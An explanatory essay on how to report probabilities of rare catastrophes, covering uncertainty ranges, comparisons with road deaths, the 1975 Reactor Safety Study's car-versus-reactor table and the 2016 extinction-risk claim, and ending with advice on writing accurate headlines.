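Many headlines avoid numbers by saying what *could* happen. In *Can > Will*, Teigen and Filkuková (2013) found that people who complete a sentence about what *can* happen tend to choose an extreme value, such as the longest time a battery might last, but people who read the sentence tend to think that the extreme outcome is fairly probable. In *It Can Become 5 °C Warmer*, Teigen, Filkuková and Hohle (2018) found the same preference for extremes in forecasts of global warming. A writer who uses "can" for a remote possibility may therefore lead readers to think it is likely.

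The bridge coverage has the opposite problem. Lee (2025), in *Bridges at risk of catastrophic ship strikes, study finds*, wrote that five bridges "could suffer" a catastrophic strike in less than 40 years. The 2025 study gave five bridges return periods of 17 to 37 years, which correspond to a 90% to 66% chance of a collision within 40 years. Here "could" describes something that is likely according to the model, but the sentence would be equally true of a bridge with a 1% chance. The model also did not estimate damage, so its results don't show whether a strike would be "catastrophic".

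"As early as" has a similar weakness when it describes a waiting time. If an accident has a constant rate, the earliest possible date is always today, whether the return period is 17 years or 17,000. A headline saying that a ship could hit a bridge "as early as next year" would be true of every bridge that ships pass under. If the writer means the 5th percentile, the date is about ten months away for the Huey P. Long Bridge and 51 years away for a bridge with a return period of 1,000 years. These dates are informative only if readers know that the chance of a collision by each date is 5%. Teigen's results suggest that without this explanation, many would take the date as a reasonable guess of when the collision will happen.

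### Ranges and trust

Forecasters sometimes leave out a range because they fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce public trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 participants in total, reported in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*. The experiments covered subjects such as immigration and global warming. Some participants saw a single number, some saw a number with a range, and others read in words that the figure was uncertain. One experiment repeated an earlier one with a national sample and a plan registered in advance. Another showed readers of the BBC News website different versions of a real article about unemployment figures.

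People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Verbal statements caused most of the fall, so a numerical range was the safer way to admit uncertainty. This is good evidence of how readers react to uncertainty in official statistics, but those statistics describe measured quantities, and their ranges are fairly narrow. In the model of accidental nuclear war by Barrett and colleagues, the upper end of the range was 350 times the lower end. The BBC experiment can't show how readers would react to a range that wide.

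An older study, *Presenting Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment* (Johnson and Slovic, 1995), is closer to the case of rare accidents and less reassuring. It tested imitation news stories about environmental health risks on residents of Eugene, Oregon, in three experiments with between 180 and 272 participants each. Some stories gave a single estimate of the risk and others a range. Some readers took the range as a sign that the government agency was honest, and others as a sign that it was incompetent. Readers also found a risk of one in a million less credible than one of one in 1,000, so they may disbelieve a forecaster who reports a very small probability, even without a range.

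The two studies' results may be compatible, because trust can fall slightly on average while some people trust the source more and others trust it less. The studies also differ in subject, date and the size of the risk, and it is unclear which difference matters most.

Even readers who trust a range may misunderstand it. *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) reports three studies that asked people which values inside a range they thought most likely. The answers varied widely. People who were good with numbers more often thought the middle values were likelier than the ends, and adding a best estimate led more people to think so. That reading is wrong for some ranges. The 2026 study estimates a collision every 15 to 40 years for the Fred Hartman Bridge in Texas, but the two ends come from measuring the same pier with and without its protection. The calculation doesn't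 make 27 years more likely than 15 or 40. Japan's two ranges for the Nankai earthquake are even harder to read, because each assumes a different model.

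## When is a comparison with road deaths fair?

A small probability is easier to grasp beside a familiar one, so writers often compare rare catastrophes with the risk of dying on the road. For this they need the catastrophe's *individual annual risk*, one person's probability of dying from it within one year:

individual annual risk = yearly rate × share of people killed.

Suppose the country with the fertiliser warehouses has 10 million people, and that its explosions, one every 50 years, kill 100 people each on average. That is an average of 2 deaths per year, so the average resident's risk is 1 in 5 million per year. Road statistics usually give deaths per 100,000 people per year, and on that scale the risk is 0.02.

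### Current road death rates

The World Health Organization's press release *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026) puts the number of people killed on the world's roads in 2025 at 1.16 million. With about 8.2 billion people alive, that is 14 per 100,000. The other figures in the table come from the UN Statistics Division's *Extended Report 2026 Goal 3* (2026), the summary *Quick Facts 2024* by NHTSA, the American road safety agency, and the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* (2025).

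| Place | Year | Road deaths | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 2025 | 1.16 million | 14 |
| Low-income countries | 2021 | – | 21 |
| High-income countries | 2021 | – | 8 |
| United States | 2024 | 39,254 | 11.5 |
| Great Britain | 2024 | 1,602 | 2.4 |

Both national rates have fallen since. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* gives 36,640 American deaths, or just under 11 per 100,000 people. TRL (2026), a British transport research organisation, reports a final count of 1,538 deaths in Great Britain for 2025, or about 2.3 per 100,000. The British rate is about a fifth of the American one, so the same catastrophe risk looks about five times as large when compared with British road deaths.

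### A worked comparison

Consider a catastrophe that would kill 10% of humanity and has not happened in the 81 years since 1945. Under the Jeffreys prior, its yearly rate λ has a gamma posterior with a shape of ½ and an exposure of 81 years. If the road risk is 12 per 100,000, close to the American rate, the ratio of the catastrophe's risk to the road risk is

R = 0.1λ/0.00012 = 833λ.

The mean of λ is 1 in 162 per year, which gives an individual risk of 62 per 100,000, about 5 times the road risk. The median of λ is only 1 in 356 per year, so the median ratio of individual risk to road risk is about 2.3, with a 90% range from about 0.02 to 20. The two risks are equal when λ is 1 in 833 per year, and there is a 66% chance that the true rate is higher.

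The mean is the right figure for a person's own probability of dying next year. The 66% is the forecaster's confidence that the catastrophe is the larger risk. A writer who reports only that the catastrophe is "five times as dangerous as the roads" leaves out a one in three chance that it is less dangerous.

The 10% is usually also a guess. Suppose the forecaster thinks the catastrophe is equally likely to kill 1%, 4% or 25% of humanity, which still averages 10%, and thinks the share killed is unrelated to the rate. The table compares this case with the original one and with the uniform prior.

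| Assumptions | Mean ratio | Median ratio | 90% range | Chance that the catastrophe is the larger risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys prior, kills 10% | 5.1 | 2.3 | 0.02 to 20 | 66% |
| Jeffreys prior, kills 1%, 4% or 25% | 5.1 | 0.9 | 0.006 to 27 | 48% |
| Uniform prior, kills 10% | 10 | 7.1 | 0.5 to 31 | 91% |

Uncertainty about the share doesn't change the mean ratio, because the average of the product of two unrelated quantities is the product of their averages. But it lowers the median ratio below 1, so the catastrophe is now slightly more likely than not to be the smaller risk. If the more frequent catastrophes were the milder ones, the rate and the share would be related, and multiplying their averages would overstate the mean.

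### Making the two figures comparable

Both risks should cover the same period. Over 80 years, a road risk of 12 per 100,000 adds up to just under 1%. In the first example, a person's risk from the catastrophe is 0.1λ per year, so the predictive formula gives a probability of dying from it within 80 years of

1 − (81/(81 + 0.1 × 80))^½ = 4.6%.

That is 4.8 times the road risk, slightly less than the ratio for one year. Comparing the 4.6% with the yearly road rate would make the catastrophe look almost 400 times as dangerous. The formula also assumes that the catastrophe could happen more than once. If the first one ended the danger, for example because the survivors gave up the weapons, the lifetime risk would be 2.9%, or three times the road risk.

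The two risks should also apply to the same people. If each warehouse explosion kills 100 of the 200 people who live around the warehouse, the neighbours' risk is half of 1 in 5,000 per year, or 10 per 100,000. That is close to the American road rate and 500 times the explosion risk averaged over the whole country. Hellman makes a similar point about nuclear terrorism in his handout for Stanford students. If New York has a 10% chance of being the target and the attack kills 10% of its people, a New Yorker's risk is one hundredth of the chance of an attack. A rancher in remote Arizona has almost no risk. Road risk also varies within a population. Worldwide in 2021, it was 22 per 100,000 for men and boys and 7 for women and girls, according to the UN Statistics Division.

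The outcomes also have to match, so the chance of dying in a crash should be compared with the chance of dying in a war, not the chance that a war happens. A 1% yearly chance of a war that kills 10% of people is 87 times the American road death rate, but multiplying by the share killed gives a 0.1% yearly chance of dying, which is only about 9 times the road rate. The term "car crash" can mislead too, because more than half of the people who die on the world's roads are on foot, on bicycles or on motorcycles, according to WHO. Published totals also differ. The National Safety Council, an American charity, counts 42,789 motor-vehicle deaths in 2024, 9% more than NHTSA, because it includes deaths off public roads and deaths up to a year after the crash.

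A forecaster should check that the rate and the share of people killed describe the same event. *Nuclear weapons*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, lists a survey estimate of 0.39% per year for a nuclear war that kills at least a million people. At that rate, the average person's annual risk of death would be 0.05 per 100,000 if such a war killed exactly a million people, and 39 per 100,000 if it killed 10% of humanity. Combining the rate for a broad definition with the share killed in the worst case would give a large risk that neither estimate supports.

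Finally, readers need to know that the risk of dying on the road is estimated from a count and the risk of a catastrophe from a model. According to an essay published by Madan, abundant crash data, sorted by place and age, make estimates of road risk reliable enough for insurers, whereas the only nuclear war so far took place under circumstances that no longer apply. In Great Britain, the Department for Transport has compared police reports with death registrations and found that very few road deaths, if any, go unreported.

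*Global, regional, and national burden of road injuries, 1990–2023* estimates that 1.34 million people died on the world's roads in 2023, with a 95% interval from 1.04 to 1.58 million. The top of that interval is about 1.5 times the bottom. In the worked example, the top of the range for the ratio is about a thousand times the bottom, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the estimate for the catastrophe.

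### Nuclear war and car crashes

Several researchers and journalists have claimed that nuclear war is about as likely as a car crash to kill a person, or more likely. Each claim depends on the yearly chance of war and the share of people it would kill. This table shows the product of those two numbers as an individual annual risk per 100,000 people.

| Yearly chance of war | War kills 1% | War kills 10% | War kills everyone |
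|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

Beard, who studies human extinction at Cambridge, uses the middle cell in an essay for the university's humanities research centre, CRASSH. A 0.1% yearly chance of war and a 10% chance of dying in it give a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, or 1 in 125 over 80 years. Beard describes this as "about as high as your risk of dying in a motoring accident". That is roughly true in the United States, but it is four times the current risk on British roads.

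The 0.1% is a judgement based on four earlier estimates, which range from 0.001% to 7% or more per year and describe different events. The model by Barrett and colleagues covers only war between the United States and Russia, while an expert survey gave 0.05% for a nuclear war that could cause human extinction. Beard argues that the variety of methods allows "some confidence" in a figure around 0.1%, and adds that the true figure could be considerably higher. But using different methods is reassuring only if the results are similar, and these are not. The 10% share is an assumption, as the essay acknowledges. The arithmetic is correct and shows that the two risks *could* be similar, but the match depends on the choice of two round numbers.

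Hellman's figures imply a much larger risk. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) reports his claim that a child born today has at least a 10% risk of an early death from nuclear war. An article in Vice compares his 10% with a 1 in 112 chance of dying in a car accident and a 1 in 7 chance of dying of cancer. It concludes that nuclear war is far more likely to kill someone than a car accident is, and only slightly less likely than cancer.

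The Stanford University handout explains the 10%. A 0.1% yearly chance of war over a life of 78 years gives 7.8%, which Hellman rounds to the nearest power of ten to avoid suggesting too much precision. The calculation also assumes that a full-scale war would kill most people. Without the rounding, the risk is nearly nine times the car figure and about half the cancer figure. If the war killed 10% of people, the risk would be 0.78%, slightly below the 0.89% for cars. Hellman and Beard use the same yearly chance of war, so the tenfold gap between their results comes almost entirely from how deadly they assume the war would be.

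Vice notes that Hellman prefers a yearly rate of 1%, though he considers it less well supported. This helps explain the words "at least", but the risk could still be below 10% if the yearly rate were lower or the war less deadly.

Seth Baum told a conference in Vienna in December 2014 that a nuclear war is, "on average", more likely to kill any one of us than a car crash. He repeated the claim the following month in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *January Newsletter*. Baum had helped build the 2013 model of accidental war between the United States and Russia, which can be used to check the claim. The world's road death rate fell from 18 per 100,000 in 2010 to 15 in 2021. At the model's median probability of 0.9% per year, the risk of dying in a war would exceed that rate if the war killed more than about 2% of humanity. At the lower end of the model's 90% range, 0.02% per year,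 the war would have to kill 75% to 90% of humanity. The claim is plausible at the model's central estimate, but car crashes could be the greater danger if the true probability is near the lower end. The words "on average" also matter, because people in a country under attack would face a far higher risk than people elsewhere.

### What equal expected deaths hide

Two hazards that kill the same number of people on average can differ in most other ways. In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, the risk communication consultant Sandman (2016) repeats an example he first published in 1987. Hazard A causes 50 deaths a year, scattered across the country. Hazard B has a 10% chance of killing all 5,000 residents of a single neighbourhood within ten years. Both have an expected toll of 50 deaths a year. Sandman says people will probably accept the first and certainly not the second. He attributes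 this to "outrage", his term for the features of a risk that upset people regardless of how much harm it is likely to do.

Emotion aside, the hazards in the example also differ in how much risk they impose on each person exposed. In a country of 340 million people, hazard A gives each person a risk of about 1 in 7 million per year. Hazard B gives each resident of the neighbourhood a risk of about 1 in 100 per year, nearly 70,000 times as high. The residents have good reason to object, even though the national average is the same for both hazards.

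Timing matters even when a catastrophe threatens everyone equally. A catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity, or 820 million people, once every 700 years on average would have about the same expected annual toll as the world's road crashes. At the present rate, road crashes will kill nearly 12 million people over the next ten years, with each year's total close to the average. Over the same period, the catastrophe has a 98.6% chance of killing nobody and a 1.4% chance of killing at least 820 million people. Even over 80 years, the chance that it doesn't happen is 89%.

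People can learn from road deaths and correct their mistakes. A government that lowers a speed limit can compare the deaths before and after, and anyone who states a wrong death rate will soon be contradicted by new counts. But after a safety measure against a rare catastrophe, decades would most likely pass without a death whether or not the measure worked.

Deaths that come all at once also do more damage than the same number spread over centuries. After a car crash, the victim's family still has hospitals, courts, employers and a food supply. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity could disable all of these and cause further deaths, which the 10% may or may not include. The individual annual risk leaves out the harm to survivors.

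If a government pays more to prevent a death in a catastrophe than one on the road, it could save more lives on average by moving money to road safety. This argument against giving deaths in catastrophes extra weight is reasonable if deaths are the only harm and the estimates for both risks are reliable. It is much weaker for a nuclear war, where neither condition holds.

### Do such comparisons help readers?

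Covello, Sandman and Slovic advised against most comparisons of this kind in *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons*, a 1988 manual for chemical plant managers. They sorted comparisons into five ranks by how acceptable they expected the public to find them. The top rank included comparing a risk with the same risk at another time, or with an official standard. The bottom rank was for comparisons between unrelated risks, such as those of a factory's emissions and of driving a car.

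Roth, Morgan and colleagues tested this ranking two years later in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* They asked four groups to judge the acceptability of 14 statements that the manual gives as examples. The judgements did not correlate with the manual's ranking. This is good evidence against treating the ranking as a rule, but it doesn't show that comparisons with driving are helpful. A person can find a statement acceptable without understanding the risk any better, and people who live beside a real plant may be less tolerant of its manager's comparisons.

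People object to comparisons with unrelated risks partly because of choice. They usually choose to drive, feel in control of the car and are used to the danger, and Sandman lists all three among the features that make a risk less upsetting. A plant manager who tells the neighbours that his emissions are safer than their drive to work therefore seems to be telling them what they ought to accept. The comparison can also fail when the aim is to warn people, as with nuclear war. Sandman says that people accurately rate car crashes as one of the larger risks in their lives, yet often drive carelessly, so hearing that nuclear war is equally dangerous may not worry them much.

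Sandman adds that any driver can name ways to reduce their risk on the road, such as wearing a seat belt or not driving late at night, whereas many people believe that nothing they do could prevent a nuclear war. For them, stressing the size of the risk could lead to fatalism, and a comparison with road deaths shows how large the risk is without showing what to do about it.

The case for making comparisons is that governments have to choose between risks anyway. *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War* (Baum 2018) argues that decisions about disarmament and about keeping weapons on alert trade one risk against another, so estimates of the risks, though difficult to make, should arguably be central to those decisions. Hellman argues that an estimate can be useful even if it is accurate only to within a factor of ten or a hundred. He would accept a yearly chance of nuclear war of 1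 in 100 million, but not 1 in 100.

A rough comparison with road deaths can be useful. If a catastrophe's risk is probably within a factor of 50 of the road risk, nobody should dismiss it as negligible, and governments that spend heavily on road safety have a reason to ask what they spend on preventing the catastrophe. The comparison can't show which risk is larger, because a modest change in the assumptions reverses their order.

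A comparison with road deaths is usually less informative for choosing between safety measures than a comparison of the catastrophe's risk with and without each measure. Barrett and colleagues made this second kind of comparison for accidental nuclear war.

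## What went wrong in two published comparisons with road deaths?

In 1975 the American nuclear regulator published a table in which cars were more than a million times as likely as reactor accidents to kill a person. In 2016 researchers in Oxford wrote that an extinction event was more than five times as likely as a car crash to kill a typical person. Both comparisons used a reliable figure for road deaths and a doubtful one for the catastrophe, and both publishers later distanced themselves from what they had published.

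### One chance in 5 billion

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first full attempt to calculate how often accidents would happen at American nuclear power plants and how many people they would kill. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed about 60 people for three years. They used fault trees to estimate how often a reactor core would melt, and a computer to work out the harm for 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and exposed population. The executive summary set the result beside ordinary risks, mostly taken from statistics for 1969:

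| Cause of death | Deaths in a year | Chance per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 55,791 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Fires and hot substances | 7,451 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Air travel | 1,778 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Lightning | 160 | 1 in 2 million |
| Accidents at 100 reactors | – | 1 in 5 billion |

The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress abolished it, had begun the study in 1972. According to *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history named after the study's official number, the commission had wanted such figures for years. The commission's 1957 study had described an alarming worst-case accident without realistically estimating how unlikely it was. In the 1960s a contractor put the yearly probability of a catastrophe between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million billion, and the commission realised that these numbers were too optimistic to use.

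Rasmussen's fault trees were a great improvement, but the commission soon used the results to reassure people. In 1974 its chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind twice in poker. Critics objected that anyone can calculate poker odds far more exactly than the odds of a meltdown.

The figure of 1 in 5 billion leaves out most of the deaths expected from a reactor accident. According to a footnote, the summary's graphs count only deaths soon after an accident, for consistency with fires and plane crashes, for which no data on later deaths were available. This makes reactors look safer by comparison, because radiation can cause cancers decades later. The table evidently uses the same rule. For the 15 million people living within 25 miles of a reactor, a risk of 1 in 5 billion means 0.003 deaths a year. But elsewhere the same summary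 lists two expected deaths a year from reactors among these people, almost 700 times as many.

The summary doesn't explain the gap, but later cancers could account for it. The study estimated that an accident with a one in a million chance per reactor per year would cause 170 potentially fatal cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, or about 5,000 over 30 years. With 100 reactors, accidents of this size alone would cause an average of 0.5 cancers a year, about 170 times the 0.003 early deaths. The summary played these cancers down because they would be hard to detect among the 17,000 that the exposed population would have each year anyway.

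The same list gives 4,200 car deaths a year among the 15 million neighbours. Using two reactor deaths a year instead of 0.003 makes cars 2,100 times as dangerous as reactors, rather than 1.25 million times. Reactors still look much safer, but the smaller ratio would have given readers a very different idea of the difference.

The table also omits the uncertainty. Notes under the graphs give a factor of 5 either way for the probabilities of reactor accidents and a factor of 4 for the number of deaths. If both estimates were too low by those factors, 1 in 5 billion would become 1 in 250 million, before counting any cancers.

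There was too little operating experience to check these estimates. Commercial reactors of the types studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melting. By the rule of three, this rules out only rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year, far above the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000. Even if the true rate had been 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no melt in that time would have been 82%.

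No record existed for the later steps. The study's figures imply that about one melt in 150 would quickly kill ten or more people, and one in 5,000 would kill at least a thousand. These proportions came from models of how radioactive material would escape and spread, and of how quickly people would leave the area.

### The review and the accident

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, complained in 1977 that the study's presentation gave a misleading impression of certainty. The regulator appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. In their September 1978 report, they criticised the study's assumptions about weather and evacuation, and its treatment of fires, earthquakes and human error. The study had examined only two reactors in detail, and only accidents that began at full power.

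The regulator responded in a policy statement of 18 January 1979, which one of its lawyers, Stephen Lewis (1979), later sent to a licensing appeal board. According to the statement, the reviewers could not determine whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they concluded that the error margins were much too narrow, partly because the data were often inadequate and partly because Rasmussen's team could not quantify failures with a common cause. They also called the executive summary "a poor description of the contents of the report". Harold Lewis told the regulator that it was a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, and not really a summary.

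The regulator withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not consider the study's figure for the overall risk reliable. Its staff could still use parts of the study where the data were good enough, and the regulator supported wider use of the method. The New York Times ran the headline "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study", which did not make clear that the regulator had withdrawn only part of its support.

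The reviewers also thought that fault trees, combined with adequate data, were the best tool available for estimating accident probabilities, and that the study gave the most complete picture of those probabilities so far. Thomas Wellock, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, reports in its web history *The Reactor Safety Study* that they also complained of "indefensible" calculations and a summary with "soothing tones". A calculation can be useful for finding weak points in a reactor even if its final figure is untrustworthy.

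Some defenders thought the study had overstated the danger. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which compares the Lewis review with earlier reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, concluded that the study's average result was most likely 12 times too high and that, if it was too low, the error was a factor of less than four. But the company also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13, so both sides agreed that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty.

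On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the policy statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted. About 50 American plants were operating in 1975. If that number had stayed the same, they would have accumulated roughly 375 reactor-years by the time of the accident. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one melt by then was about 2%. At five times that rate, the top of the study's range, it was 9%.

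The accident therefore suggests that the estimated rate was too low, although a single event is weak evidence. Whether a partial melt should count is also debatable. The study assumed that the containment building would eventually fail after a core melted, but Three Mile Island exposed the public to little radiation.

In other ways the accident supported the study. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks of cooling water and mistakes by operators contributed more to the risk than people had thought, and both played a part at Three Mile Island. Official inquiries then called for more risk assessment, and the method that the regulator had treated with caution in January gradually came back into use.

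Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis review, said in a 2015 lecture quoted by Bartel that the study's frequencies were "more or less right". The worldwide accident record up to 2012 supports this only loosely. If the frequency were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of core accidents on three or more occasions in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years would be between 1% and 4%. Excluding Chernobyl, because the study did not cover its type of reactor, leaves two occasions, and the chance of two or more is 9% to 17%. The estimate may have been several times too low, but it was far better than the ones the commission had received in the 1960s.

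### From a modelling assumption to a headline

The 2016 claim started from a figure of 0.1% a year in the 2006 Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change. Nobody had calculated that figure as a risk. The report's lead author, the economist Nicholas Stern, saw no good reason to value people less merely because they will live later, except that humanity might die out before they are born. He therefore reduced the weight given to future welfare by 0.1% a year, which leaves people living a century from now with about 90% of the weight of people today.

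A high figure was the cautious choice in that calculation, because a larger allowance for extinction would have given future people less weight and weakened the case for cutting emissions now. The same figure is no longer cautious when it is used to show how dangerous the world is.

Ten years later, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016), a report that the Global Priorities Project in Oxford produced with the Global Challenges Foundation, used the figure. Sandman, who followed the affair for a journalist, reports that the main text said the Stern Review had "suggested" a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction. A full-page quotation in large type called this an "estimate" and added that, if the estimate was correct, a typical person's risk from extinction was more than five times their risk from car crashes.

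"More than five times" fits the world's road death rate at the time. The rate was 18 per 100,000 people in 2010, and 0.1% is 5.6 times that. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, made the comparison over a century and put the risk of dying in a car crash at less than 2%. The arithmetic was sound, and readers could at least see from the words "if this estimate is correct" that the comparison depended on the 0.1%.

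Robinson Meyer's *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely* (2016), published in The Atlantic on 29 April 2016, repeated the comparison in its subtitle without the condition. The article also applied it to "the average American", whose chance of dying in a crash it gave as 1 in 9,395 per year. For that person the ratio would be about nine, not five. A blog's copy of the article, *the most important report ever human* (2016), preserves the sentence saying that the Stern Review "estimated" the risk at 0.1% a year.

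Each retelling changed the claim a little more. In the Fortune article *Don't Worry About Car Crashes*, Geier (2016) wrote that the Stern Review believed the figure, and misprinted the lifetime chance of dying in a crash, 1 in 120, as 1.2% instead of 0.8%. BioEdge's *The end is nigh!* attributed the figure to unnamed scientists and said the risk might be as high as 0.2%. HughPickens.com's post on the technology site Slashdot, *Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely*, presented 0.1% as the Global Challenges Foundation's own estimate of extinction from climate change or accidental nuclear war, although Stern had made no calculation for either cause.

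A critic on Tumblr traced the number to its source and pointed out that it was only an assumption. According to Sandman, the Global Priorities Project responded with a page of errata that accepted the main criticism and linked to it. The critic and the project agreed on how the distortion had happened but not on how far it was deliberate. The project also persuaded The Atlantic to revise its article and add a note explaining that the original had presented "an economic modeling assumption" as a scholarly estimate. But the note gave the figure as a ".01 chance" per year, which is 1%, ten times too high.

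Sandman gives another example of assumptions being reported as a forecast. In 2004 a health economist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention entered assumptions about a fairly mild flu pandemic into a computer program, which returned 2 to 7.4 million deaths. Many news reports described this as the agency's prediction for bird flu.

### Did the critics find the right mistake?

In *Atrocious Math Mars Atlantic "Mass Extinction" Article*, Salil Mehta, a statistician who had worked for the US Treasury, objected first that the comparison mixed periods of different lengths. The press coverage did compare a 9.5% chance of extinction in a century with a 1 in 120 chance of dying in a crash during a lifetime. A newborn American could expect to live 79 years, and the average living American another 43. The table shows how much the mismatch matters if both yearly risks stay constant.

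| Period | Extinction, at 0.1% per year | Fatal car crash, at 1 in 9,395 per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.10% | 0.011% | 9.4 |
| 43 years | 4.2% | 0.46% | 9.2 |
| 79 years | 7.6% | 0.84% | 9.1 |
| 100 years for extinction, 79 for crashes | 9.5% | 0.84% | 11.4 |

The mismatch inflates the American ratio by about a quarter. Extinction is still about nine times as likely as a fatal crash after the correction, if the 0.1% is right. Mehta added that crash deaths are concentrated among younger people. That would change the ratio for a 20-year-old or an 80-year-old, but the lifetime figure for crashes already averages over all ages.

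Mehta's second objection was that a catastrophe that happens only once every few centuries has a low probability at first, which then "ramps higher", so he cut the extinction risk by two thirds. But under a constant rate, the danger is the same every year. Only the chance that the catastrophe has happened *by* a given date rises. Mehta compared the supposed increase to a Poisson distribution, which can rise before it falls, but that distribution describes how many events happen in a fixed period, not when they happen.

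Mehta then took off another third because people live less than 100 years. Together with the earlier adjustment, this reduced his figure from 0.1% to 0.02% per year, roughly the road risk. But a shorter life lowers a person's total risk, not the risk in any one year, and it lowers the total risk of dying in a crash too. Without the two adjustments, his figure is 0.1%.

Mehta also complained that the report had rounded the yearly risk to a single digit, but Stern's 0.1% was not a rounded measurement. If it had been, the rounding would have mattered, because the measured rate could have been anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15%, and the American ratio anywhere from about 5 to 14. Mehta never asked the more important question of where the 0.1% came from.

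Almost no evidence supported the assumed 0.1% yearly risk of extinction. Snyder-Beattie, one of the report's co-authors, later helped show that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 87,000. Nearly all of a 0.1% risk would therefore have to come from human-made dangers, and the record for those is short. At 0.1% per year, humanity had a 92% chance of surviving the 81 years since 1945, so its survival is almost as likely at that rate as it would be with no risk at all. If the risk stayed at 0.1% per year, humanity would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving another 10,000 years.

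History can support a more modest comparison. According to *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely*, experts can identify only two events in the past 2,000 years that killed more than a tenth of humanity, the Plague of Justinian in the 540s and the Black Death in the 1340s. That rate is also 0.1% per year, by coincidence. If each plague killed about 15% of the world's people, the average person's risk of dying in such an event was 15 per 100,000 per year, close to today's worldwide road death rate of 14. But this is the risk of dying in a catastrophe that most people survive. The estimate also depends on two plagues from before modern medicine and excludes the danger from nuclear weapons and other new technology.

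Researchers still have no firm figure for extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review, attributes the "deep uncertainty" to the possible causes having been either very rare or unprecedented. In the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of extinction over the coming century. That is about 0.18% per year, or 17 times the 1 in 9,395 chance of an American dying in a crash. Ord, unlike Stern, meant his number as an estimate of the danger, but it is one person's judgement. It also covers catastrophes that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects without killing everyone, so using it as the probability of death in an extinction event would be a new error.

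The failure of the 2016 comparison does not show that extinction is less likely than a fatal car crash. Sebastian Farquhar, who co-wrote the report, told The Atlantic that people wear seat belts even though a crash on any one journey is unlikely, and that governments should prepare for unlikely catastrophes in the same way. Sandman thinks this argument still holds after the correction. It does support taking some precautions, but deciding how much to spend on them requires some idea of the probability.

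### A reassuring error and an alarming one

Each error helped its publisher's case. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted to show that reactors were safe, and the Global Priorities Project wanted people to take neglected dangers more seriously. This does not prove that either organization meant to mislead, but people tend to check a number less carefully when it supports what they already believe.

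The project corrected its mistake within weeks, but the nuclear regulator took more than three years to act, and did so only after pressure from Congress. Critics had raised many of the problems when the study was still a draft, and the reviewers found that Rasmussen's staff had ignored or evaded some of these comments. The delay seems to have done less damage to regulation than to public debate. When the regulator's staff searched for decisions that had relied on the study, they found only three matters that needed another look.

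False reassurance can make people neglect a real danger, while a false alarm can divert money from larger dangers and make the next warning less credible. Which is worse depends on the danger and how people respond to it, so a forecaster has no general reason to prefer one error to the other.

The reactor study's table probably put the risks from reactors and cars in the right order, even though it greatly exaggerated the gap. For people living near American reactors, the two risks would have been equal only if the study's figure of two deaths a year had been 2,100 times too low, which is far beyond any error the reviewers suggested. In the extinction comparison, it is unknown which risk is greater. The average American is equally likely to die in an extinction or on the road if the yearly chance of extinction is 1 in 9,395, and nobody has evidence that can show whether the true chance is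 above or below that.

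## How should the headline be written?

Many people read only the headline, so it should still be true if they stop there. Together, the headline and the first sentence should give the event, the period, the probability with its range, and whether the forecast rests on counts, a model or judgement. For the fertiliser warehouses, with two explosions in the past 100 years, they could read:

> Deadly warehouse explosion has a 1 in 5 chance of happening by 2036
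>
> Two explosions in the past century suggest about a 20% chance that another will kill ten or more people within ten years, though the true figure could be between 6% and 42%.

The 20% and the 90% range come from the Jeffreys prior. The first sentence defines "deadly" as ten or more deaths and says that the estimate rests on only two cases. If the estimate came from a fault tree instead, the sentence should say that engineers modelled the risk. For a survey, it should say that experts judged the risk.

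### Four phrases to replace

The table uses the warehouses again, this time with a known, constant rate of 2% per year, and counts from December 2026.

| Misleading headline | Problem | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "Explosion expected in 2076" | 2076 is the mean, and the chance of an explosion in that particular year is below 1% | "Explosion has a 50% chance of happening by 2061" |
| "Explosion overdue" | Quiet years do not raise a constant risk | "Chance of an explosion is still 2% a year" |
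| "Explosion every 50 years" | It sounds like a timetable | "18% chance of an explosion within ten years" |
| "Explosion could come as early as 2027" | This is true of any accident that is possible at all | "5% chance of an explosion by mid-2029" |

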